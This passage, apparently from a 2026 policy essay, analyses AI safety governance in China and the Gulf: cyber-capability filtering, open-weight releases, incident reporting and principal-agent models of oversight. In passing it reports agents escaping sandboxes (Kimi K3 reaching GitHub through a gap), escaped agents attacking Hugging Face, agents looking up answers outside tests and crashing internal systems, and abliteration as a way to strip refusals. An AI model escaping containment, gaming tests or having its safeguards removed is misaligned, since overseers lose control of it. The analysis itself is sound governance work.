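| Tencent | Reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 | Before its release in November | Possibly |
| Alibaba | Scaled down offensive abilities and withheld the weights of its latest flagship | By November | Possibly |

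The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he was already using Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's online service on 23 October, a week after the draft appeared. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had removed cyber material from the text it used midway through training and from later trial-and-error exercises. Moonshot had also trained a second version without these measures for comparison. A company could hardly have done all this in a week with a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot may have heard about the draft in advance, but no public evidence shows this.

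The filtering also had a modest effect. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still outscored its predecessor, so Moonshot had only slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

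Tencent fits the draft's timing best, but it had already published the weights of a Hy4 preview on 29 August, and nobody can withdraw those copies. Alibaba had withheld the weights of an earlier flagship, Qwen 3.7 Max, in May, so its latest decision to withhold weights may have more to do with selling access than with export controls.

Beijing could still have influenced all four companies through earlier signals. In May, the government issued guidance under which agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and product recalls. On 1 September, a CAC official, Wang Lihong, said that recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". The third safety framework followed two weeks later. Only the May guidance came early enough to affect Z.ai's August release, but Moonshot and Tencent had time to respond to all three.

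Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, seems to have taken much of his thinking about safety from American AI companies, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). Anthropic had kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. In July, Tang wrote to staff that the world's leading models were being delayed because of such risks, and argued that more powerful models needed stronger safeguards. The article also suggests that legal and reputational risk made safety work easier to justify inside Z.ai.

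Developers with customers abroad have good reason to worry about their reputation. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A foreign bank may hesitate to buy from a developer whose model appears in such reports. Investors were also an audience for Tang's letter, which came during a share sale that raised about $4 billion. Some of the people involved may simply be worried about AI safety. Tang had signed an international statement on the subject in 2024, two years before the share sale.

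So the draft may have strengthened a change already under way, but it didn't start it. Reducing hacking ability mostly makes up for lost access control. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it can't choose who runs the model, but it can limit what they can do with it. Reducing hacking ability may also help human control a little, since a model that is worse at breaking into computers should be worse at breaking out of a sandbox, but it doesn't make the model more likely to stop when told to.

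### A new model every six days

Careful testing takes time, and developers have little to spare. Between 16 July and 29 August 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai released at least eight models between them, or about one every six days. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to hold back its weights for about two weeks while security partners tested it. Alibaba published another open model during that time, and Tencent followed almost immediately.

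Prices are falling too. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for Kimi K3 three months earlier. Open weights add to the pressure on prices because other companies can sell the same model. Seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, when Moonshot released the model's weights. Moonshot's licence protected some of its income by requiring large providers to make a separate agreement with the company.

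American export controls also make computing power scarce. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' rental of large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. A week later Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule. VOA reported that one source thought the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases might grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

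In the two-task model, scarce chips raise g. A chip that runs safety tests can't train the next model at the same time, so every hour of testing makes performance harder to achieve. Moonshot's comparison is a small example, since the company had to use computing power on a version it never meant to release in order to find out how well its filtering had worked. Slower releases could also give staff more time for testing, but a developer that has waited months for chips will probably be in a hurry to use them.

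### Weights that nobody can recall

Chinese developers adopted open weights early. Stanford HAI recounts that many first built their models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Publishing weights attracts programmers who might not trust or pay for a Chinese online service, and Alibaba's Qwen series is now among the most downloaded in the world. Xi's speech in July also urged countries to encourage open source. Three days later Alibaba, which had withheld the weights of its previous flagship, was releasing Qwen 3.8 Max with open weights. Willison reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson suspected a connection, but this is only a guess based on the timing.

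A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Z.ai protects its online version of GLM-5.3 with separate software that looks for harmful cyber activity. That software doesn't come with the downloaded weights, so Z.ai also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. But people can disable these refusals cheaply through a method called abliteration, in which they find the patterns inside a model that produce refusals and suppress them without retraining it. The same method could presumably remove political refusals, in which case open weights would weaken output control too.

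Suppose a fault does the same amount of harm every week, and the developer discovers it after four weeks. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can fix the fault and limit the harm to four weeks' worth. If the weights are public and people keep using the faulty version for two years, the total harm is 26 times as great. A ruler should therefore want much more testing before an open release. The developer has less reason to do that testing, because most of the extra harm happens on other people's computers after those people have stopped paying attention to who made the model.

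The release of GLM-5.3 shows that a short review may achieve little. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights, warned organisations about flaws the model had found in their software, and kept a public ledger of those flaws. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had openly staged a release for safety reasons. But it criticised Z.ai for setting a release date for the weights before it had the test results, and noted that the company hadn't said whether it would test tampered versions of the model.

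Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involved taking control of a program through a flaw in its code. In the results Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 succeeded completely in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. The previous GLM model had never succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai and favours restrictions on Chinese AI. If the figures are right, anyone could download a model with two-thirds the success rate of one that Anthropic had judged too risky for general release.

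Z.ai also has a poor record on such promises. It was the only Chinese company to sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and by February 2025 an independent tracker had found no evidence that it had carried out any of the five main parts. Tang's letter promised resources on the order of 10 billion yuan for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. This research could help people keep control of advanced models, but the promised resources are so far only a plan.

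### DeepSeek and its new shareholders

DeepSeek was once the developer least dependent on outsiders, because Liang had refused external investors for years. In early April 2026 it was reportedly seeking $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. A month later it was discussing raising up to $4 billion at a valuation of as much as $50 billion, with a national AI fund leading and a state chip fund also involved, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). The stated purpose was to offer shares to employees, because rivals were hiring them away.

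DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June, according to Dina (2026) in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*. In October it raised nearly $16 billion more from leading technology investors and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang, the founder, has kept control of the company, partly by leading the June round himself, and that he told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

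State shareholders could use their influence to ask for better shutdown tests. They could also ask DeepSeek to use more Chinese chips, which are easier to count and which the chip fund exists to promote. DeepSeek already works with Huawei to run its models on Huawei processors. The state has also been tightening its control over AI funding. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, and since April 2026 strategic AI companies have reportedly needed approval to accept American investment, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). All of this favours control over supply over better shutdown tests, and a state fund that has paid a high price for its shares also wants DeepSeek to grow.

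DeepSeek also registered its overseas releases with MOFCOM in October. Registration doesn't show whether anyone tested a model, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek's shareholders and paperwork therefore tie it more closely to the centre than a year ago, but it hasn't had to meet a new standard of human control.

### How well the prediction fits

The developers broadly fit the prediction that output control survives delegation better than human control. They censor political answers even when this loses them foreign customers, and failing to censor can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. The same companies got failing grades for assessing dangerous capabilities and published little about loss of control. Part of this gap could come from how it was measured, since NewsGuard tested what models said while SemiAnalysis counted what companies disclosed.

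The steps that developers took without a binding rule seem to count against the prediction, but most of them concerned hacking, one of the easier dangers to measure. Moonshot could report a score, Anthropic could test GLM-5.3 itself, and CrowdStrike could trace real attacks to a DeepSeek model. Open weights make outside testing easier because a foreign rival can examine them without the developer's permission. Developers may therefore have acted first on the danger that outsiders could most easily check, even though those outsiders weren't Chinese officials.

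Chinese developers may also have done less about loss of control because their models were less capable. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they saw incidents like those in America. This explanation was weakening by October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came second to Claude Opus 5.5 among the leading models Willison compared on one general index. American developers have also faced more pressure from their staff, some of whom have publicly called for a slowdown. If Chinese employees spoke as freely, their companies might test more even without a new rule.

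The hardest alternative to exclude is that Beijing wants censorship more than it wants human control. A fairly cheap experiment could help test this. Researchers would use the same jailbreak, in Chinese, to ask one developer's public chatbot for political criticism and for an anthrax recipe. A regulator can check for either by asking the chatbot a question, so if the political filter held and the anthrax filter failed, ease of checking couldn't explain the difference. The more likely reason would be that developers expect a much harsher penalty for the political answer.

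## How rulers try to close the gap

A ruler who wants developers to worry as much about their model giving out an anthrax recipe as about it giving the wrong political answer can raise the penalty for the recipe or increase the chance of catching them. He has similar choices with police forces, city governments and contractors. Autocrats send out inspectors, punish some offenders to deter others, place loyal people inside companies, collect data without going through local officials, and put relatives in charge of important firms. In the multitask model, these tools either raise the agent's reward for controllability or help the ruler measure it. How well they work depends largely on what an agency or firm does when it discovers a failure that nobody above it knows about.

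### Whether to report a failure

An official will report a failure only if he would lose less by reporting it than he would expect to lose by hiding it. His expected loss from hiding it is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a city's AI agent alters police records without instructions. The police chief would lose 3 units by reporting this, perhaps through a smaller budget. If he hid it and his superiors found out, he would lose 10, but the chance of that is only 20%. His expected loss from hiding it is therefore 2, so he hides it.

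A ruler who suspects this cannot fix it by doubling both penalties. The penalty for reporting becomes 6 and the expected penalty for hiding becomes 4, so the chief still keeps quiet. The chief reports only when the chance of discovery is higher than the penalty for reporting divided by the full penalty for hiding. In this example, that ratio is 30% both before and after the doubling.

| What the ruler changes | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | What the chief does |
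|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Hides |
| Doubles both penalties | 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Hides |
| Doubles only the penalty for hiding | 3 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Reports |
| Halves the penalty for reporting | 1.5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Reports |
| Raises the chance of discovery to 50% | 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Reports |
| Lets outsiders look too, with their own 20% chance of finding it | 3 | 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 | Reports |

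Halving the penalty for reporting gives the chief less reason to prevent failures, because he now loses only 1.5 when something goes wrong, instead of 2. Doubling the penalty for hiding avoids this problem, but a penalty that already ends a man's career can't be doubled, and many penalties for hiding are close to that. Raising the chance of discovery makes the chief both more honest and more careful, because he now loses 3 when something goes wrong.

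### Inspections and campaigns

The chance that inspectors find a fault is the chance that they visit times the chance that they recognise it. If inspectors visit half of all police bureaus each year and recognise one fault in five, they will find 10% of faults. Visiting every bureau would raise this to 20%, which is still too low to get the chief to report. Training the inspectors to recognise four faults in five would raise it from 10% to 40% without any extra visits.

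Chinese regulators have tried to make their inspections harder to predict. Since 2015 the State Council has told them to choose companies and inspectors at random and to publish the results. An official who doesn't know the date of an inspection can't prepare for it, and a randomly chosen inspector is less likely to be a friend. This works better for restaurant kitchens than for AI agents, because more inspectors can recognise a dirty kitchen than can assess an AI agent.

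Beijing also uses campaigns, which concentrate inspections and punishments in a short period. Before an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2014, officials around the capital closed factories and kept cars off the roads. Residents called the clear sky "APEC blue", and the smog returned after the guests left. A police bureau could cut an AI agent's permissions for a month and then restore them. Campaigns are more useful for output control than for human control, because a sweep can remove a banned text from every chatbot, while human control can weaken again with the next software update.

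### Making examples of companies

China's campaign against its technology firms from 2020 to 2022 shows how quickly a threat to one firm can affect others. On 24 October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants sell only on its platform. Within days, regulators summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their own conduct, and many quickly published promises to comply.

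The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review two days later and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws, and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The charges mostly concerned how Didi collected and protected personal data, so this part of the campaign relates to access control.

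In these cases the centre's wishes reached companies within days and were hard to misunderstand. But regulators mostly punished conduct that people outside the firm could see. Merchants and rivals had complained about Alibaba's exclusive contracts for years, and a share listing in New York is public. A threat to punish any firm whose agent ignores a shutdown command would reach firms just as fast, but they would know that Beijing was much less likely to find out if an agent did so.

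The campaign also reduced growth, which the ruler wanted too. Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars, and in March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He tried to calm investors by promising that the clean-up would finish soon. Companies had reason to conclude that the pressure would pass, as local officials often conclude when policy swings.

### Party members and one-percent shares

Someone inside a company may notice a fault that an inspector would miss. The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three full Party members. The organisation's secretary can pass on instructions and report problems without going through the city government. In a private company, however, the secretary is often one of the managers, so he earns his living from the same launches and sales as the people he is supposed to watch.

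The state also buys small shareholdings that carry special rights. In April 2021 a company backed by the CAC and other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. It chose an official whose background was in propaganda and internet regulation. Such a director can object to a product before its launch, earlier than any inspector would see it. He is well placed to defend output control, but would need engineers' help to judge whether people could stop an AI agent.

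The Party also tries to change what its members believe. On 30 September 2026 the AI scientist Zeng Yi wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, that nobody should deploy artificial superintelligence until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. In his newsletter, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, says he expects many of the essay's ideas to be new to officials. If Zeng persuades them, they may work on human control even without a reward. But they will still have targets to meet, and Zeng warned against putting competition ahead of governance.

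### Why autocrats restrict outside alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways in which the United States Congress supervises government agencies. In a "police patrol", it sends its own people to look for violations. In a "fire alarm", it gives citizens, interest groups and courts a way to complain, and acts when they do. Congress often prefers the fire alarm because other people do the searching and their complaints show which violations they care about.

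Journalists, judges and independent researchers could do the same for a ruler. They would find some faults that his inspectors missed, and some of these outsiders would understand AI better than he does. But when a newspaper exposes a failure in a police system, the population and the ruler's rivals learn of it too. A court that can make the police open their logs might one day ask to see the ruler's logs. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, observe that a dictator who allows media freedom shares his power with whoever controls or influences the media.

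The same two economists explored this choice with Sergei Guriev in 2009. In their model, free media help a dictator see whether his officials are doing their jobs, but also make it easier for people to unite against him. A ruler with plenty of oil needs competent officials less, so he has less reason to accept that risk. They found that autocracies with more oil did have less media freedom, which matters for the Gulf states' AI companies too.

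Rulers often settle for complaint systems whose reports only they can see. China's petition offices and telephone hotlines collect complaints from citizens, and the security agencies tolerate some public anger at local officials because it draws discontent away from the central leadership, according to Weber. The complaints and anger give Beijing some information about a corrupt mayor, but they work less well when the person affected doesn't know that an algorithm was involved.

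### What Chinese firms must report

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, are meant to get news of failures to Beijing quickly. A company that discovers a serious incident has four hours to report it to the provincial cyberspace office, which has another hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, and bodies under the central government have two. The company must describe the incident, its response and the probable cause, and send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

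Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information already contained the main duties. The measures standardised how companies classify and report incidents.

Several clauses affect the police chief's calculation. A company that had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the harm and reported on time may receive a lighter punishment or none, so it has less to fear from reporting. A company that hides an incident faces a heavier punishment if hiding it leads to serious harm. Two other measures make discovery more likely: the CAC runs an incident hotline and encourages outsiders to use it, and companies must require their maintenance firms by contract to tell them about incidents.

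The leniency is least useful to companies with the most to hide, because a company that never tested its system can't show that it took reasonable precautions. Reporting may still be expensive for such a company. Fines under the personal information law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. If the company instead hides a fault that happens to do no serious harm, the clause on heavier punishment doesn't apply.

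Many failures of human control would also be too small to count. For an ordinary company, Zhong Lun lists these as the most relevant thresholds:

- an interruption to essential services for more than 100,000 people, or for more than 30% of the population of one or more prefectures;
- a leak of important data that seriously threatens national security or social stability;
- a leak of more than a million people's personal information;
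- direct losses above 5 million yuan.

An agent that leaves its sandbox and reads a few files before an engineer stops it would probably meet none of these. A ruler should want to hear about that case so he can fix the fault before an agent with more powerful tools does the same thing. The measures also leave incidents involving state secrets to separate guidelines, which probably cover many of the systems that the police and intelligence services run.

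Colville points out that the measures require notice to the authorities but not public disclosure. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several incidents.

### Z.ai's ledger

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai opened its public ledger of software flaws on 14 August 2026, it claimed its models had found more than 2,400. Four days later the total was 2,436, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the security firm noze. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of these and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, which is normal while programmers write fixes. One Chinese security company, Clouditera, had submitted more than half the findings.

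Z.ai later removed the ledger and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville treats this as a sign that companies can disclose only what the government permits, though he doesn't cite an order to remove the ledger. Z.ai had said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, so a wish to protect unrepaired software doesn't easily explain the removal.

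State databases may also publish less. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, a voluntary government database called the CNVD published fewer flaws after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. The think tank believes the database's operators were probably waiting for flaws to be fixed before publishing them.

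In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program that the foundation maintains. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Other firms could conclude that it was risky to disclose a flaw to the public or a foreign organisation before telling the ministry.

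The ledger recorded flaws in other people's software, not occasions when Z.ai's own agents disobeyed, so its removal provides little direct evidence about human control. But researchers lost a way to follow what the model could do. If Chinese developers come to see public lists as dangerous, they will probably be no more willing to publish their own failures.

### An alarm that worked

In September 2026, Chinese programmers discovered that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was uploading their code to overseas cloud servers without their consent. They complained on social media, and within days Z.ai apologised, disabled some features and published the assistant's source code, according to The Indian Express (*China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*). The regime didn't stop the complaints from spreading, and they seem to have been more effective than most inspections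 could be.

The outsiders were not always reliable. The company Chengming Technology said ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including database passwords, then withdrew the claim and said its evidence was wrong. Z.ai commissioned an assessment from the security firm NSFOCUS and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry. The assessment found that the uploaded code had been deleted. Users had reason to want a second opinion, because only Z.ai held the key to the encrypted files and NSFOCUS had contributed 205 findings to Z.ai's ledger.

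This was mainly a failure of access control, and users could see it on their own computers. Nobody outside the police can observe an agent in a police network that way.

### Whether private reports are enough

A ruler could argue that he needs to know about failures and the public does not. A private report can reach Beijing within five hours, while a newspaper investigation might take months. Publicity could also help attackers, or frighten people away from a system after its fault was fixed. If every company reported honestly, he could learn most of what he needed without giving journalists any power over him.

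When no failures are reported, a ruler can't tell whether there were none or someone hid them. Provincial offices that receive the reports may want to protect a leading local employer. A company reports more honestly in private when an outsider might publish the story, even if he never does, because it has to consider what he might find. In the table above, adding outsiders with a 20% chance of discovering the failure was enough to make the police chief report it to his superiors.

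Victims can also raise the alarm. Colville notes that Hugging Face was the first to tell the public that escaped OpenAI agents had attacked it, and that OpenAI published its own account later. A Chinese victim would have to report a serious enough incident to the authorities, but might hesitate to tell anyone else.

For now, the best public record of such problems in China is the developers' technical papers. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have described agents that used a network connection to look for answers outside the test, and DeepSeek's agents also brought down internal systems. Colville found no paper in which an agent broke through a properly configured sandbox, and says no outside evaluator has shown this either. That is hard to reconcile with the report that Kimi K3 got past the British institute's sandbox, unless that sandbox had a gap. The American start-up Frontier Security had left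 a gap in the sandbox for its own test of K3, and the model used it to reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code, directly.

Private reporting offers citizens much less than it offers the ruler. If a faulty system puts someone on a watch list, that person needs to know about the fault to challenge the listing. Even if a private report gets the system repaired, the person may not get back the job or the trip they lost.

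### Seeing past local officials

A ruler can also try to collect information without asking anyone to report it. The best test again comes from pollution. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues studied what happened in China when automatic monitors replaced readings that local officials could alter. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The increase came from correcting the false figures that central government had been getting, not from dirtier air.

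Local officials then had a reason to interfere with the monitors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton yarn into the air inlets of monitoring stations to lower the readings, and in 2017 a court sent several of them to prison. A direct feed may make cheating harder, but officials can still tamper with the instrument instead of falsifying the report.

"One-screen governance" applies the same idea to public order. It is meant to let senior leaders watch events anywhere in the country from a command centre, without waiting for reports to pass through officials who might play down a riot or exaggerate a success. Weber describes one system covering Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, and another covering Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. Together they cover about a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still passes through several layers of officials.

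More data doesn't always produce a better decision. In the autumn of 2024, students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities watched with cameras and drones for weeks but failed to foresee how popular the rides would become. They abruptly banned the rides in November, after tens of thousands of cyclists had blocked the highway.

The screen also makes it harder for the centre to blame local officials. Weber argues that if citizens believe Beijing can see everything, they may ask why it ignores their complaints. Some rulers might prefer not to know about a minor failure if knowing made them responsible for it.

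A mayor may find it harder to hide a riot from Beijing, but the leaders can't tell from the screen whether the AI that chooses the pictures has missed one. This is the larger problem for controllability. The leaders have replaced some officials in the chain of delegation with a system whose work is also hard to check.

### Whoever runs the screen

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, calls this difficulty a "verification gap". A ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but he can't realistically check the information and drafts that reach him. Real power then moves to whoever selects the documents, writes the first draft or defines what counts as good performance. Niu develops the argument from Chinese imperial history.

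Under the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. Over time, the eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, they could delay a report about a famine until after he had approved a war. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but he had too many documents to write every answer himself, so he usually accepted the draft.

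An AI system could do both jobs. If a command centre receives 10,000 reports a day and its software shows the leader the 20 it ranks highest, an aide could hide a report by moving it from twentieth place to twenty-first, without deleting it or changing a word. A fault in the ranking could hide the report by accident, and the leader couldn't tell tampering from a failure of human control.

Niu also tested whether governments with more digital services have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, using data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. A rise of 0.1 in a country's online services score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. The score had no clear association with the number of incidents per person.

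The estimate is weak. It is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a second method that does give a significant result relies on only six countries. Niu acknowledges that the quieter countries may simply be safer. The sample also includes no autocracies, where officials have more ways to keep a failure out of the news. The history explains how someone could gain power through a ruler's screen, but the data don't show that this has happened.

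Niu recommends "auditable friction", meaning deliberate pauses and records that let people check what a system left out. A ruler could, for example, ask a second team to search the other 9,980 reports for anything he should have seen. That team would need to understand the software and be free to embarrass the people who run it, and the ruler would still have to decide how far to trust the team.

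### How a rational ruler ends up badly informed

Egorov and Sonin's model shows why he may not want a very capable team. A ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable, so he appoints an adviser who receives a signal about it. The adviser's competence is the chance that his signal is right. If the signal indicates danger, he can warn the ruler, or lie and hope for a reward from the opposition when the ruler falls. He betrays the ruler if the reward is larger than

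w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ)

where w is his pay for loyalty, π is the punishment if he lies and the ruler survives, q is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and θ is the adviser's competence.

Suppose a ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, pays his adviser 1 and punishes a traitor with a loss of 4. If the adviser's signals are right 90% of the time, he can be 69% sure that a warning is true, and he will betray the ruler for any reward above about 3.2. If his signals are right 60% of the time, he can be only 27% sure, and the opposition would have to offer more than 14.3.

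Egorov and Sonin's model of viziers is based on this trade-off between loyalty and competence. Their newer model follows a ruler over time. A ruler who has executed his rivals has fewer challengers, but must expect to be executed himself if he loses power. With more to lose, he puts more weight on loyalty and chooses a less competent adviser. That makes serious mistakes more likely, even though he has acted rationally at each step. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble" and think it can form even in states with elaborate institutions.

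They offer Russia as an example. Vladimir Putin has relied increasingly on old acquaintances and has given as many as seven of his former bodyguards high government posts. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who didn't fully support the war. This history fits the model but doesn't test it, since other things can also make leaders misjudge a war.

The same trade-off could apply to inspectors of AI, though Egorov and Sonin don't discuss them. A frightened ruler may prefer an inspector who recognises one fault in five to one who recognises four in five, and so receive fewer reports of faults.

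### Companies run by the ruling family

The Gulf monarchies have tried to avoid long chains of delegation by keeping AI close to the ruler. In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 and became its chairman. Humain began as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which he also chairs. In October 2025 the fund and the state oil company, Aramco, announced a plan for Aramco to take a significant minority stake in Humain.

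A chain this short lets a ruler make his wishes clear. The crown prince can tell Humain's chief executive directly that he wants a tested off switch, and dismiss him if he doesn't provide one. No city government has to pass on the instruction or balance it against its own targets. Much of a family member's wealth and safety also depends on the regime, so he should care about a disaster that could bring it down.

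Neither man's position gives him the skill to judge the test. Both companies have depended on professional managers to judge it, Peng Xiao at G42 and Tareq Amin, a former telecoms executive, at Humain. A prince who doesn't know which questions to ask is in much the same position as a loyal police chief, but with less time, since the crown prince is also prime minister and chairs many other bodies. He can still hire engineers to check his managers' work, if he trusts the engineers and lets them bring him bad news.

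Closeness to the ruler can also be a danger. Sheikh Tahnoun oversees G42, national security and some of Abu Dhabi's largest investment funds. There is no public evidence that he threatens his brother, but a ruler worried about palace coups would see a drawback in giving one relative so much money, data and influence. Other autocrats try to reduce this risk by splitting their security agencies.

G42 has made some public commitments on human control. In Seoul in 2024, it signed the same safety commitments as Z.ai, and in February 2025 it published a safety framework. The chairman's interest may have helped, but G42 also needed to reassure its American partners. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and placed its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. A published framework is only weak evidence that anyone has carried out its tests.

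Both companies have given up much of their supply control by relying on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Those requirements could improve access control, because a company that breaks them risks being refused more chips. But the reports go to the US government, which wants to know whether China can use the chips and has much less reason to ask whether a Gulf police force can switch off its AI agents.
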